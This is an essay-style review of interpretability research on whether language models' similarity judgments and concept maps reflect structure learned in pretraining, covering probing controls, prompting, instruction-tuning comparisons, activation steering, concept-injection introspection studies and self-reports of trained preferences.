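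A random-weight control is harder to interpret when the method includes a trained classifier. *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models* (Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues, 2023) trained probes to read grammatical properties such as tense and case from the activations of two models, using 247 tasks in 42 languages. The probes averaged 90.4% accuracy for one model and 91.8% for the other. When the models' weights were random, the probes still reached 67.0% and 70.1%, compared with 41.0% for always giving the most common label.

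The random networks hadn't learned any grammar. Hiding the neighbouring words or shuffling the sentence made almost no difference to the probes on them, so these probes must have relied mostly on which word they were given. Acs and colleagues therefore decided against using random networks as a baseline. Subtracting 67.0 from 90.4 wouldn't measure what pretraining contributed, because the two probes may have solved the task in different ways.

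### A prompt in place of a probe

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tried to avoid the trained classifier by having the model itself give the label. They showed GPT-2 a sentence followed by the words in question, and took whichever label had the highest probability as the next token. Written instructions worked poorly with GPT-2. They therefore placed a prefix of 20 or 200 artificial tokens before the text and adjusted the prefix on a large set of labelled examples. These are the percentages of correct labels, with a small neural network as the conventional probe:

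| Task | Prefix, pretrained | Probe, pretrained | Prefix, random weights | Probe, random weights | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| part of speech | 94.3 | 94.0 | 13.1 | 47.9 | 12.6 |
| type of phrase | 86.7 | 82.1 | 36.0 | 45.2 | 35.7 |
| type of named entity | 93.8 | 88.4 | 15.9 | 35.9 | 15.9 |
| role in the sentence | 85.5 | 84.1 | 33.4 | 53.1 | 33.4 |
| whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 90.5 | 87.1 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 |

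The prefix did best on the pretrained model, and on the random one it learned little more than the most common label. Li and colleagues conclude that the prefix adds little knowledge of its own, and that GPT-2 therefore encodes all five properties.

Li and colleagues' second control suggests the opposite. They randomly assigned a part of speech to each distinct word, so pretraining couldn't have taught GPT-2 the answers. The prefix still got 74.5% right, more than the small neural network (69.6%) or a linear probe (48.8%). When GPT-2's weights were random, the prefix's score fell to 7.7%. Li and colleagues argue that this drop shows that success on the control task depends on the model's representations as well as on the probe.

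That is true, but the pretrained model supplied only a clear record of which word it had read. The prefix must have learned which arbitrary label went with that word, and it could have learned some of the real labels in the same way. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a trained prefix may learn the task. Its failure on the random network shows only that it needs a working model, as did some of the optimised prompts for factual questions. Their objection to probes therefore applies to their own method too, but not to a question that a researcher writes in advance, because nobody has fitted that question to the answers.

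### What ten examples can teach

*Prompting Language Models for Linguistic Structure* (Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer, 2022) tested GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, without any additional training. The prompt contained ten sentences with each word tagged by part of speech. The model then tagged a new sentence one word at a time, with its earlier tags left in the prompt, and got 83.6% of the tags right. Instruction tuning can't explain this result, because GPT-NeoX is a base model.

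Blevins describes the method, structured prompting, as "confirming that these models have implicitly learned these structures during pretraining" in The Gradient's *What Do LLMs Know About Linguistics?* The argument is that a few examples contain too little information to teach the task, so nearly all the knowledge must already be in the model. To see how much the labels themselves contributed, Blevins and colleagues changed them:

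| Labels in the examples | Parts of speech correct |
|---|---|
| original tags, such as NOUN | 83.6% |
| English names, such as "noun" | 78.1% |
| arbitrary numbers from 11 to 27 | 62.0% |
| original tags, shuffled between the classes | 41.4% |

The model could learn which number stood for nouns only from the ten example sentences. But those sentences contain few of the words it then had to tag, so it must have drawn on earlier knowledge to sort the rest. When the tags were shuffled, 61.4% of its mistakes came from giving a word its real tag instead of the one that matched the examples. It also tagged words such as "walk" and "plants", which can be nouns or verbs, correctly at least 80% of the time, so it wasn't using a memorised list with one tag per word. Together these results make a good case that the knowledge comes from pretraining.

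The word "implicitly" is harder to defend. GPT-NeoX was trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. Blevins and colleagues searched the Pile for the tags and found "NOUN" about 33,000 times in the format of treebanks, which are collections of sentences with grammatical labels. They found none of the test sentences, but the model had clearly seen the task. They suggest that the drop of 5.4 points with English names measures the benefit of having seen it.

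This is probably an underestimate. A model that learned from treebanks which words are "NOUN" could translate the tag into "noun", so using English names doesn't remove what the labelled sentences taught it. A list giving each word its most frequent tag also scored higher than a smaller model, GPT-J, which reached 79.0%, and therefore higher than the 78.1% with English names. However, the list drew on the whole training set, while the model saw ten sentences. Structured prompting thus supports the claim that pretraining taught GPT-NeoX the parts of speech. Finding out whether ordinary prose would have been enough would require retraining the model without the treebanks.

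### Seventy-seven models and one triplet task

Most maps of concepts come from instruction-tuned models, and the tuning seems to matter a great deal. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) put 35,000 triplet questions to each of 77 open models. Each question asked which of two objects was more similar to a third, using 128 of the 1,854 object concepts in the THINGS database. The researchers fitted a 30-dimensional embedding to each model's choices, then used Procrustes analysis to compute R², the share of the variation in a human embedding that the model's embedding accounts for. The human embedding came from 4.7 million judgments by 12,340 people.

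They tested each training and design choice separately, then all of them in one regression, which explained 78% of the variation in R² between models:

| Training or design choice | Tested separately | Coefficient in the regression |
|---|---|---|
| instruction tuning | t = 5.11 | 0.13 |
| width of the multi-layer perceptrons | r = 0.40 | 0.049 |
| width of the activation vectors | r = 0.54 | 0.048 |
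| longest text the model accepts | r = 0.35 | 0.042 |
| number of attention heads | r = 0.52 | −0.045 |
| pretraining on images as well as text | no effect | −0.102 |
| number of parameters | r = 0.45 | not significant |
| amount of training text | r = 0.33 | not significant |

Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor, and it was again a strong one in a repeat of the study with 213 emotion words (coefficient 0.235). The full ranking of models allows a more direct comparison because it includes 18 base models and, for each, a version tuned from it by the same developer. The average R² is 0.20 for the base models and 0.33 for the tuned ones, and tuning raised the score in 15 of the 18 pairs.

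For three models, Studdiford and colleagues also measured R² after each stage of training:

| Model | Base | Tuned on example replies | Trained on preferences | Rewarded for verifiable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Instella 3B | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.37 | – |

(They also list a Llama series, but its "base" value is identical to the ranking's value for Tulu 3 8B, a tuned model.) In both OLMo models, most of the gain came with the example replies. An Instella checkpoint from the first stage of pretraining has an R² of only 0.11. The rest of pretraining raised Instella's score by 0.13, as much as all the later tuning did.

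### New structure or better answers

A model's R² depends on how it arranges the objects and on whether it answers the question at all. Suppose a base model's arrangement would lead it to the human choice 90% of the time, but it answers in only 40% of trials and otherwise picks at random. It will make the human choice in 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 66% of trials. A model that always answers, but has a poorer arrangement that leads it to the human choice 66% of the time, would get the same score. Instruction tuning could help the first model by teaching it to answer and the second by changing its arrangement.

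The base models' scores suggest that many of them had trouble answering. The Gemma 3 base models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters have an R² of 0.13 to 0.15, while the older Gemma 2 27B has 0.37. Qwen2.5-7B has 0.10 and its predecessor Qwen2-7B has 0.29. The newer models are unlikely to have learned so much less about things like lions and banjos, and Qwen2.5-7B reaches 0.46 after tuning. Studdiford and colleagues also note that several base models scored lower than their results on a set of difficult reasoning tasks would suggest. FastText matched the human embedding notably well although it has had no instruction tuning and can't answer questions, so text alone can evidently produce a fairly human-like arrangement.

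The base model's probabilities would separate the two explanations better than its written answers do. If the question offers "car" and "banjo", the researcher computes the probability that each name comes next and counts the more probable one as the choice, even if the model would have written something else. The researcher also has to use a neutral question to correct for names that are likely in any text, and to correct separately for the order of the options. Running the same procedure on the tuned model makes the two maps comparable.

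The prompt has to lead the base model towards an answer. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models. When the prompt ended in a structured pattern for the model to complete, base models gave the permitted answers a total probability of about 90%. With a looser ending, the total fell below 10%. A preference between "car" and "banjo" means little if the two names together have a probability of 1%. Studdiford and colleagues added only the word "Answer:" for base models and recorded the output, which may not have been enough to lead the models to one of the permitted answers.

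If the base model's probabilities, measured with a suitable prompt, give nearly the same map as the tuned model's, then pretraining created the structure and tuning taught the model to express it. If they give a much worse map, the researcher can check the base model's activations. Finding the structure there would mean that tuning connected it to the answers. If the activations lack it, tuning probably created it.

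Some evidence suggests that tuning changes the arrangement. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) compared the activations of 17 base models and 15 tuned ones with people's triplet choices. Even small models' activations could agree well with people's choices, but instruction tuning appeared to bring activations closer to human judgments in some cases. Each score came from the model's best layer, so the scores don't show how much of the network changed.

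Tuning may also raise R² by moving answers towards the majority opinion. *SimBench* (2025), which tests how well models predict people's responses, found that base models did better on questions that divided people, while tuned models did better on questions where people agreed. A human embedding fitted to the pooled choices of thousands of people mostly reflects what they agree on, which would favour tuned models even if their knowledge of the objects were no better.

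All these comparisons between finished models are correlational, as Studdiford and colleagues say of their own. Developers who tune a model also choose its training text, size and much else. Many now include questions and answers in the pretraining text, so a "base" model may already have been trained on that format. Studdiford and colleagues propose training new models that differ in only one factor at a time.

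### Recalling published ratings

Psychologists have put ratings of thousands of words online, along with lists of their properties, and a model may have been trained on them. Its answers could then come from pretraining but reflect isolated memorized facts, such as "snake, danger, 6.1", rather than a feature space. The comparisons above wouldn't detect this because memorization would produce the same pattern of results. An untrained network couldn't recall the ratings, a base model could, and a tuned model could report them more easily.

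Recall of human data is a much better explanation for ratings than for triplets. The 4.7 million human judgments cover at most 0.4% of the possible triplets of THINGS objects, so remembered choices could account for very few of each model's 35,000 answers. A table of ratings needs only one number per word and scale, and the treebanks in the Pile show that research data of this kind does get into training text.

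One way to test whether the model is recalling published ratings is to collect new ones and keep them unpublished until it has answered. Suppose its answers correlate at 0.85 with the published ratings and at 0.75 with the new ones. The drop might come from recall, but the new words might also be harder or their ratings noisier. FastText is a useful comparison because it can't recall ratings. If its correlation also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, harder words or noisier ratings would explain most of the model's drop. If it stayed at 0.60, recall would be the more likely explanation.

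Invented items provide another test. A prompt might state that "a dax is a living thing that people use to cut rope" and then ask how dangerous, heavy or useful a dax is. No ratings of a dax exist, but the definition also has to combine properties that no real object has together, or the model could recognise a saw and recall its ratings. Sensible answers would show that the model can apply what it knows to a new case, but they wouldn't refute the context-formed view, since the prompt supplies the properties of the dax.

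No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run either test on a map of concepts. The nearest evidence is still Blevins and colleagues' experiment, which used arbitrary numbers in place of part-of-speech labels. Treebanks don't label nouns with a number between 11 and 27, so GPT-NeoX can't have copied those labels from its training text. But it could have recalled "NOUN" and converted it into the number from the examples.

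## Does changing the features change the answers?

A model's answers and activations can show the same arrangement of hammer, saw, snake and lizard, traceable to pretraining, even if the model doesn't use that arrangement to answer. One process could place the vectors for hammer and saw close together while another produces the answers from remembered phrases such as "hammer and saw". Both would result from training on the same text, so their results would correlate, as forced-choice answers and activations do. To show that the arrangement produces the answers, a researcher has to change it and check whether the answers change too.

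### When a match counts as representation

Philosophers of mind have a similar problem. According to one group of theories, an internal structure represents something in the world partly because the relations inside it match the relations outside. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies these theories to language models and illustrates them with place cells in rats' brains. Each place cell is active mainly when the rat is in one spot, and the cells for neighbouring spots tend to be active together. The pattern of joint activity therefore matches the layout of the area, and in several models of navigation, the brain uses this pattern to find the shortest route to a goal.

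Without that use, the match would mean very little. Williams says structural correspondences are easy to find because the elements of two structures can be paired in so many ways. If a theory required only a match, almost everything would represent almost everything else. Most theories therefore also require the system to exploit the match. Williams quotes a summary by Lee and Calder, who require that the system performs a task, that the outcome depends on a component resembling the relevant items, and that success depends on how close the resemblance is. The last requirement is testable, since slightly distorting the map should make performance slightly worse.

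If a system doesn't use a match between its internal states and some structure, the match can be a coincidence. It can also arise because the states match another structure that explains the system's behaviour more directly. For example, Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that language models' activations for colour words modestly resemble a standard space of perceived colours. The activations might reflect how people use colour words in text, which in turn depends on how colours look.

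The read-out view needs a slightly different condition from Williams's. He asks whether a model represents the world, so it matters whether the model succeeds at a task. But queries can read out a feature space correctly even when the model is wrong. If a model's answers group whales with fish because its vectors do, the answers reflect the feature space accurately, even though the grouping is mistaken.

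Beckmann and Queloz apply the exploitation criterion to a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The feature responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and it reached its highest values only for that bridge. When Templeton and colleagues fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model exploits the feature. The experiment shows that the feature can affect what the model writes, but it used a value that never occurs in normal use. It also doesn't show whether the feature determines how similar the model rates the bridge to other landmarks.

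### An intervention test for extracted structure

To test the read-out view, a researcher first has to find a feature from the activations alone and calculate how the extracted map should move if that feature changes. The researcher then makes the change inside the model and repeats the original queries to check the prediction.

If item a has the vector (1, 0) and item b has the vector (0, 1), their cosine similarity is 0. Adding b's direction to a gives (1, 1), whose cosine similarity with b is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If the answers depend on these vectors, the model should pair b with a more often after the change, and its choices among items other than a should stay the same.

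The researcher can also vary the strength. Adding t times b's direction gives (1, t), which has a cosine of t/√(1 + t²) with b. Suppose the odd-one-out task includes a third item c, perpendicular to both. The SPoSE formula, which uses dot products, then predicts how often the model will pair a with b:

| Strength t | Cosine of a and b | Predicted share of a–b choices |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.71 | 16% |
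| 0 | 0 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 45% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 58% |
| 2 | 0.89 | 79% |

A match with the whole column is much better evidence than a rise in a–b choices at one strength, because many disturbances could cause that rise but few would also make those choices rarer when the researcher subtracts the direction.

Adding random vectors of equal length controls for the effect of changing a at all. A random vector in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any given item, so adding one of length 1 to a leaves a's similarity to b close to 0 but lowers its similarity to an identical item from 1 to about 0.71. Any added vector therefore moves a away from its old neighbours, but only b's direction should move it close to b. If random vectors increase the a–b choices just as much, the feature isn't responsible for the increase.

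Strong interventions can also impair the model overall, which would change the map for reasons unrelated to the features being tested. The researcher should ask unrelated questions, such as simple sums, under the same intervention, and discard results from any intervention strength at which the model starts getting them wrong.

Adding the direction for "snake" tends to make a model write the word "snake", so a model asked whether a hammer is more like a snake or a cloud may answer "snake" for that reason alone. Asking which of the three is the odd one out avoids this problem. The model should answer "cloud" if the hammer has become more like a snake, but "snake" if the model has only become more likely to write that word. It also helps to change only the activations for the word "hammer", not those from which the model writes its answer.

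### Steering judgments of size and kind

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, came close to this test. They used 46 roughly round objects (25 artefacts and 21 fruits or vegetables), with a similar range of sizes in both groups. People and three instruction-tuned models judged which of two objects was more similar to a third, in size or in kind. For each steering method, the researchers collected 2,500 judgments from a model, fitted a two-dimensional map to them and compared it with the corresponding human map by Procrustes analysis.

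One way to steer the judgments was to name the relevant dimension in the prompt. The others kept a neutral prompt and changed the activations:

- A task vector is the activation recorded at the end of a series of worked examples.
- Difference in means subtracts the average activation for one set of examples from the average for a contrasting set.
- A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and the researcher strengthens a chosen entry.

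Prompting produced more correct judgments than the activation methods for both size and kind. These are the correlations with the human map for kind, where the study gives them:

| Method | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| neutral prompt, no steering | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| prompt that names kind | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| difference in means | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| task vector | – | 0.54 | 0.41 |
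| sparse autoencoder | – | 0.59 | – |

All the activation methods in the table did worse than no steering. The models already favoured kind when the prompt was neutral, so there was little to gain, and the added vectors seem to have disrupted the arrangement more than they sharpened it.

For size, prompting had no clear advantage in matching the human map. Naming size raised the correlation from 0.50 to 0.63 in the larger Gemma model, but left it almost unchanged in the smaller one and lowered it from 0.57 to 0.34 in Qwen. So a model can get better at choosing the object of the right size without arranging the objects as people do.

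The poor results for activation steering are only weak evidence against the read-out view, because the researchers' vectors may have missed the directions the models use for size and kind. The comparison with human maps also differs from the test above, since a model whose answers followed its own activations perfectly would still score badly if those activations arranged the objects unusually. The success of prompting is consistent with either view, because an instruction could select one dimension of a stable space or form a new arrangement.

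### Strong effects from the wrong directions

Even if steering had changed the answers as intended, the vectors might not have changed the intended feature. *Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, ICML 2026) tested this with 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model. If a steering vector encodes its concept, a sparse autoencoder should break it down into features that include the one for that concept. The matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which is not reliably above chance.

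The vectors with the largest effects on behaviour came from gradient training, which adjusts a vector step by step until it produces the desired output. These vectors were nearly perpendicular to the dictionary entries for their concepts. Vectors from analytical methods appeared to match some entries, but mostly ones for formatting and syntax.

This makes a changed answer weaker evidence of a changed feature. Suppose we give the space in the worked example a third coordinate and add (0, 0, 1) to a. The result is (1, 0, 1), which still has a cosine of 0 with b. If a later layer turned the third coordinate into a tendency to pair a with b, the answers would change as predicted even though a had moved no closer to b. A researcher therefore has to record the activations after the intervention, as well as the answers, and check that the item moved as intended.

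Shukla's result is a reason to distrust vectors chosen only for their effects. It doesn't show that concepts have no causally relevant features, because the comparison relies on the autoencoder's dictionary, which may have split a concept between several entries or missed it. Later layers might also convert a vector perpendicular to a concept's entry at one layer into the concept itself.

### Moving relations that a prompt describes

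A more successful intervention started from the geometry. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) gave models short descriptions of relations between entities, such as "The ball is left of the plane. The ball is below the shirt." The descriptions covered spatial layouts, the order of variables, social interactions, family trees and metro maps. After each description, the prompt listed all the entities again in a fixed order, and the researchers recorded the activations for these repeated names.

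They trained a linear map B to place the entities in a smaller space. With h_i and h_j for the activations of two entities, the probe reads two things from the difference between them:

distance = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖

direction = cosine of B(h_i − h_j) with p_r

The distance should be small when two entities are closely related. The vector p_r is a learned direction for a type of relation, such as "left of". In the middle layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the predicted distances had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the true ones, and the scores for relation type peaked at about 0.50 to 0.70. Both measures were close to 0 in the same network with random weights. The scores also rose during the pretraining of OLMo-7B.

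To test whether the model uses this arrangement, Diego-Simón and colleagues asked it questions such as which variable is immediately greater than y. They converted p_r back into a direction in the model's activation space, then added it to the correct entity's activation or subtracted it. In the middle layers, adding the direction raised the probability of the correct answer and subtracting it lowered that probability.

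The two changes have the same length, so general damage can't explain why their effects are opposite. But the direction might affect how prominent an entity is rather than its relation to the others. The model would then name that entity more readily whatever the question. Asking a question to which the entity is the wrong answer would distinguish these explanations, and testing random directions would show how unusual the effect is.

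This is the best evidence among these studies that a model uses a geometric arrangement to answer questions, but it supports only part of what a map of concepts requires. When the probe got the type of relation wrong, the model also tended to give the correct answer a lower logit. Errors in the probe's distances showed no such connection. The answers may therefore depend more on directions than on distances, but maps computed from answers consist of distances.

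The relations also came from the prompt, as did the grids and rings of words in earlier experiments. The ball is left of the plane only in that description, so pretraining can't have taught the model this fact. Pretraining seems instead to have produced the ability to arrange entities this way. The result therefore fits the context-formed view at least as well as the read-out view. A similar intervention on hammers and snakes would have to use relations that no prompt has described.

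### Asking the model what changed

In the concept injection experiments mentioned earlier, researchers ask the model whether it notices an intervention instead of rebuilding a map afterward. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* presented the first results in October 2025, and Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method in detail. Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations after "Tell me about" and a word, then subtracted the average for other words to get a vector for the concept. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its network, added the vector to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

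A model that always answered "yes" would detect every injection, so the false-positive rate matters as much as the success rate. The false-positive rate is the share of trials without an injection in which the model claims to detect one. Lindsey also counted a trial as a success only if the answer was coherent and the model reported an injection before naming the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength.

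Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts and two large open models. They report detection and correct naming separately, leaving out incoherent answers:

| Model | Detects an injection | Names the concept | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | up to 53.9% | up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
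| Llama 3.1 405B | up to 31.7% | up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The percentages come from the most favourable layers, and Qwen detected injections best at one layer but named concepts best at another. The false-positive rates of zero are also uncertain, because a model with a true rate of 10% would still give no false positives in 30 trials about 4% of the time.

Injection could raise the detection rate just by making the model more likely to say "yes". Lindsey checked this by injecting the same vectors before unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. Lederman and Mahowald used controls that were closer to the original question. At many layers, injection made the models say that a different model had received a thought as often as they said they had received one themselves. Even at a layer and strength without this problem, Qwen said in 29% of trials that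 it felt as though it had hands. Detection rates in the same setting were higher than 29%, so a real effect remained.

"Apple" made up 74.8% of the 4,733 wrong concepts that Qwen named, and it was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. If the models could partly read the injected vector, we would expect their wrong answers to be related to the right one, such as "river" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but don't reliably identify what it is. A map built from these names would put most of the misidentified concepts in the same place as "apple".

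A model may name an injected concept correctly without introspection, because a vector for "bread" makes it more likely to write "bread". When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection just before Qwen began its reply, it named far fewer concepts correctly. When they had the model say the concept's name before the question, naming improved by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen and detection by at most 11.4, which suggests that naming and detection depend on different processes.

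*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by examining models' internal mechanisms. It traces detection in Gemma 3 27B to a circuit in which some features respond to a disturbance and suppress others that would make the model answer "no". Naming depends largely on separate mechanisms in later layers. Detection also isn't tied to one direction. In 23.3% of the tested pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, it detected both the difference between the two concept vectors and the exact opposite of that difference when each was injected.

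The base version of the same Gemma model reported detecting a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and about 40% of trials with one, so its answers didn't show whether a thought had been injected. In OLMo-3.1-32B, false positives fell to almost zero only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Answers about injections therefore depend heavily on later training, even if pretraining created the features. They also depend on the model's tendency to refuse requests. When the researchers removed a direction associated with refusal from the tuned Gemma model, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) directly trained a model with 7 billion parameters to report injections, and the model correctly named "volcano", a concept it hadn't seen in that training.

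Like the evidence on privileged access, these results count against tables built from a model's reports about its own state, but much less against ordinary maps of concepts. Injection also adds a concept unrelated to the text, which is unusual for the model. A fairer test of the read-out view would inject the vector for "snake" at the word "hammer" and then ask about hammers.

### Preferences with a known right answer

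With features that a model learned in pretraining, nobody knows in advance what a correct report would be. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this by planting the right answer. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with a different kind of choice, such as Macbeth buying a flat. The options differed in five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight ω between −100 and 100. The decision-maker always chose the option with the higher score:

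score = ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + … + ω₅o₅

Here o₁ to o₅ are the option's values on the five attributes. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height, −60 for floor area and 0 for the rest. A flat with values of 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.8 for floor area scores 72 − 48 = 24, and one with 0.4 and 0.1 scores 32 − 6 = 26, so he picks the second. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, 5,000 in all. The training examples never stated the weights.

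They then had the models make 50 new choices for each decision-maker and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind them. These correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, where the models couldn't see their own choices, the researchers asked how heavily they weighted each attribute. The table gives the correlations between the reported weights and those estimated from the choices:

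| Models and weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| original models, asked about the planted weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| after training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| weights never planted, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| weights never planted, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Common sense can't explain the second row, because the weights were random and the original models couldn't guess them. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports share 29% of their variance with the estimated weights. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since estimates from 50 choices contain noise. For comparison, the highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

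In the third row, the researchers trained the models to report the weights of half the decision-makers and tested them on the other half, so the models hadn't just memorised the reports they were tested on. The improvement suggests that the earlier reports were less accurate partly because the models had too little training in expressing the weights.

Success on planted preferences carries over only partly to pretrained features. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training on the choices may have taught the models to report accurately as a side effect, without inspecting their own processing. The choices and the reports would then both come from the same training examples. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because nobody changed the weights inside a trained model to see whether the reports followed. It also compares reports with choices rather than with activations, so it doesn't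 show where or how the model stores a weight.

The last two rows are closer to pretrained features. They concern 100 new decision-makers, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal, whose preferences the models had to infer from what they already knew. The correlations before report training, 0.46 and 0.40, are only a little lower than those for planted weights. But common sense could produce these correlations. If a model has learned that poor people care about price, it can choose cheap cereal for Valjean and state that price matters to him without either answer depending on the other.

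Report training raised these correlations to about 0.70, although its examples contained no information about the new decision-makers. It may have improved the models' access to their own preferences, or it may have taught them to use the scale from −100 to 100 better. Changing a model's preference for cheap cereal through its activations, and asking it to report its preference weights again, would help distinguish these explanations.
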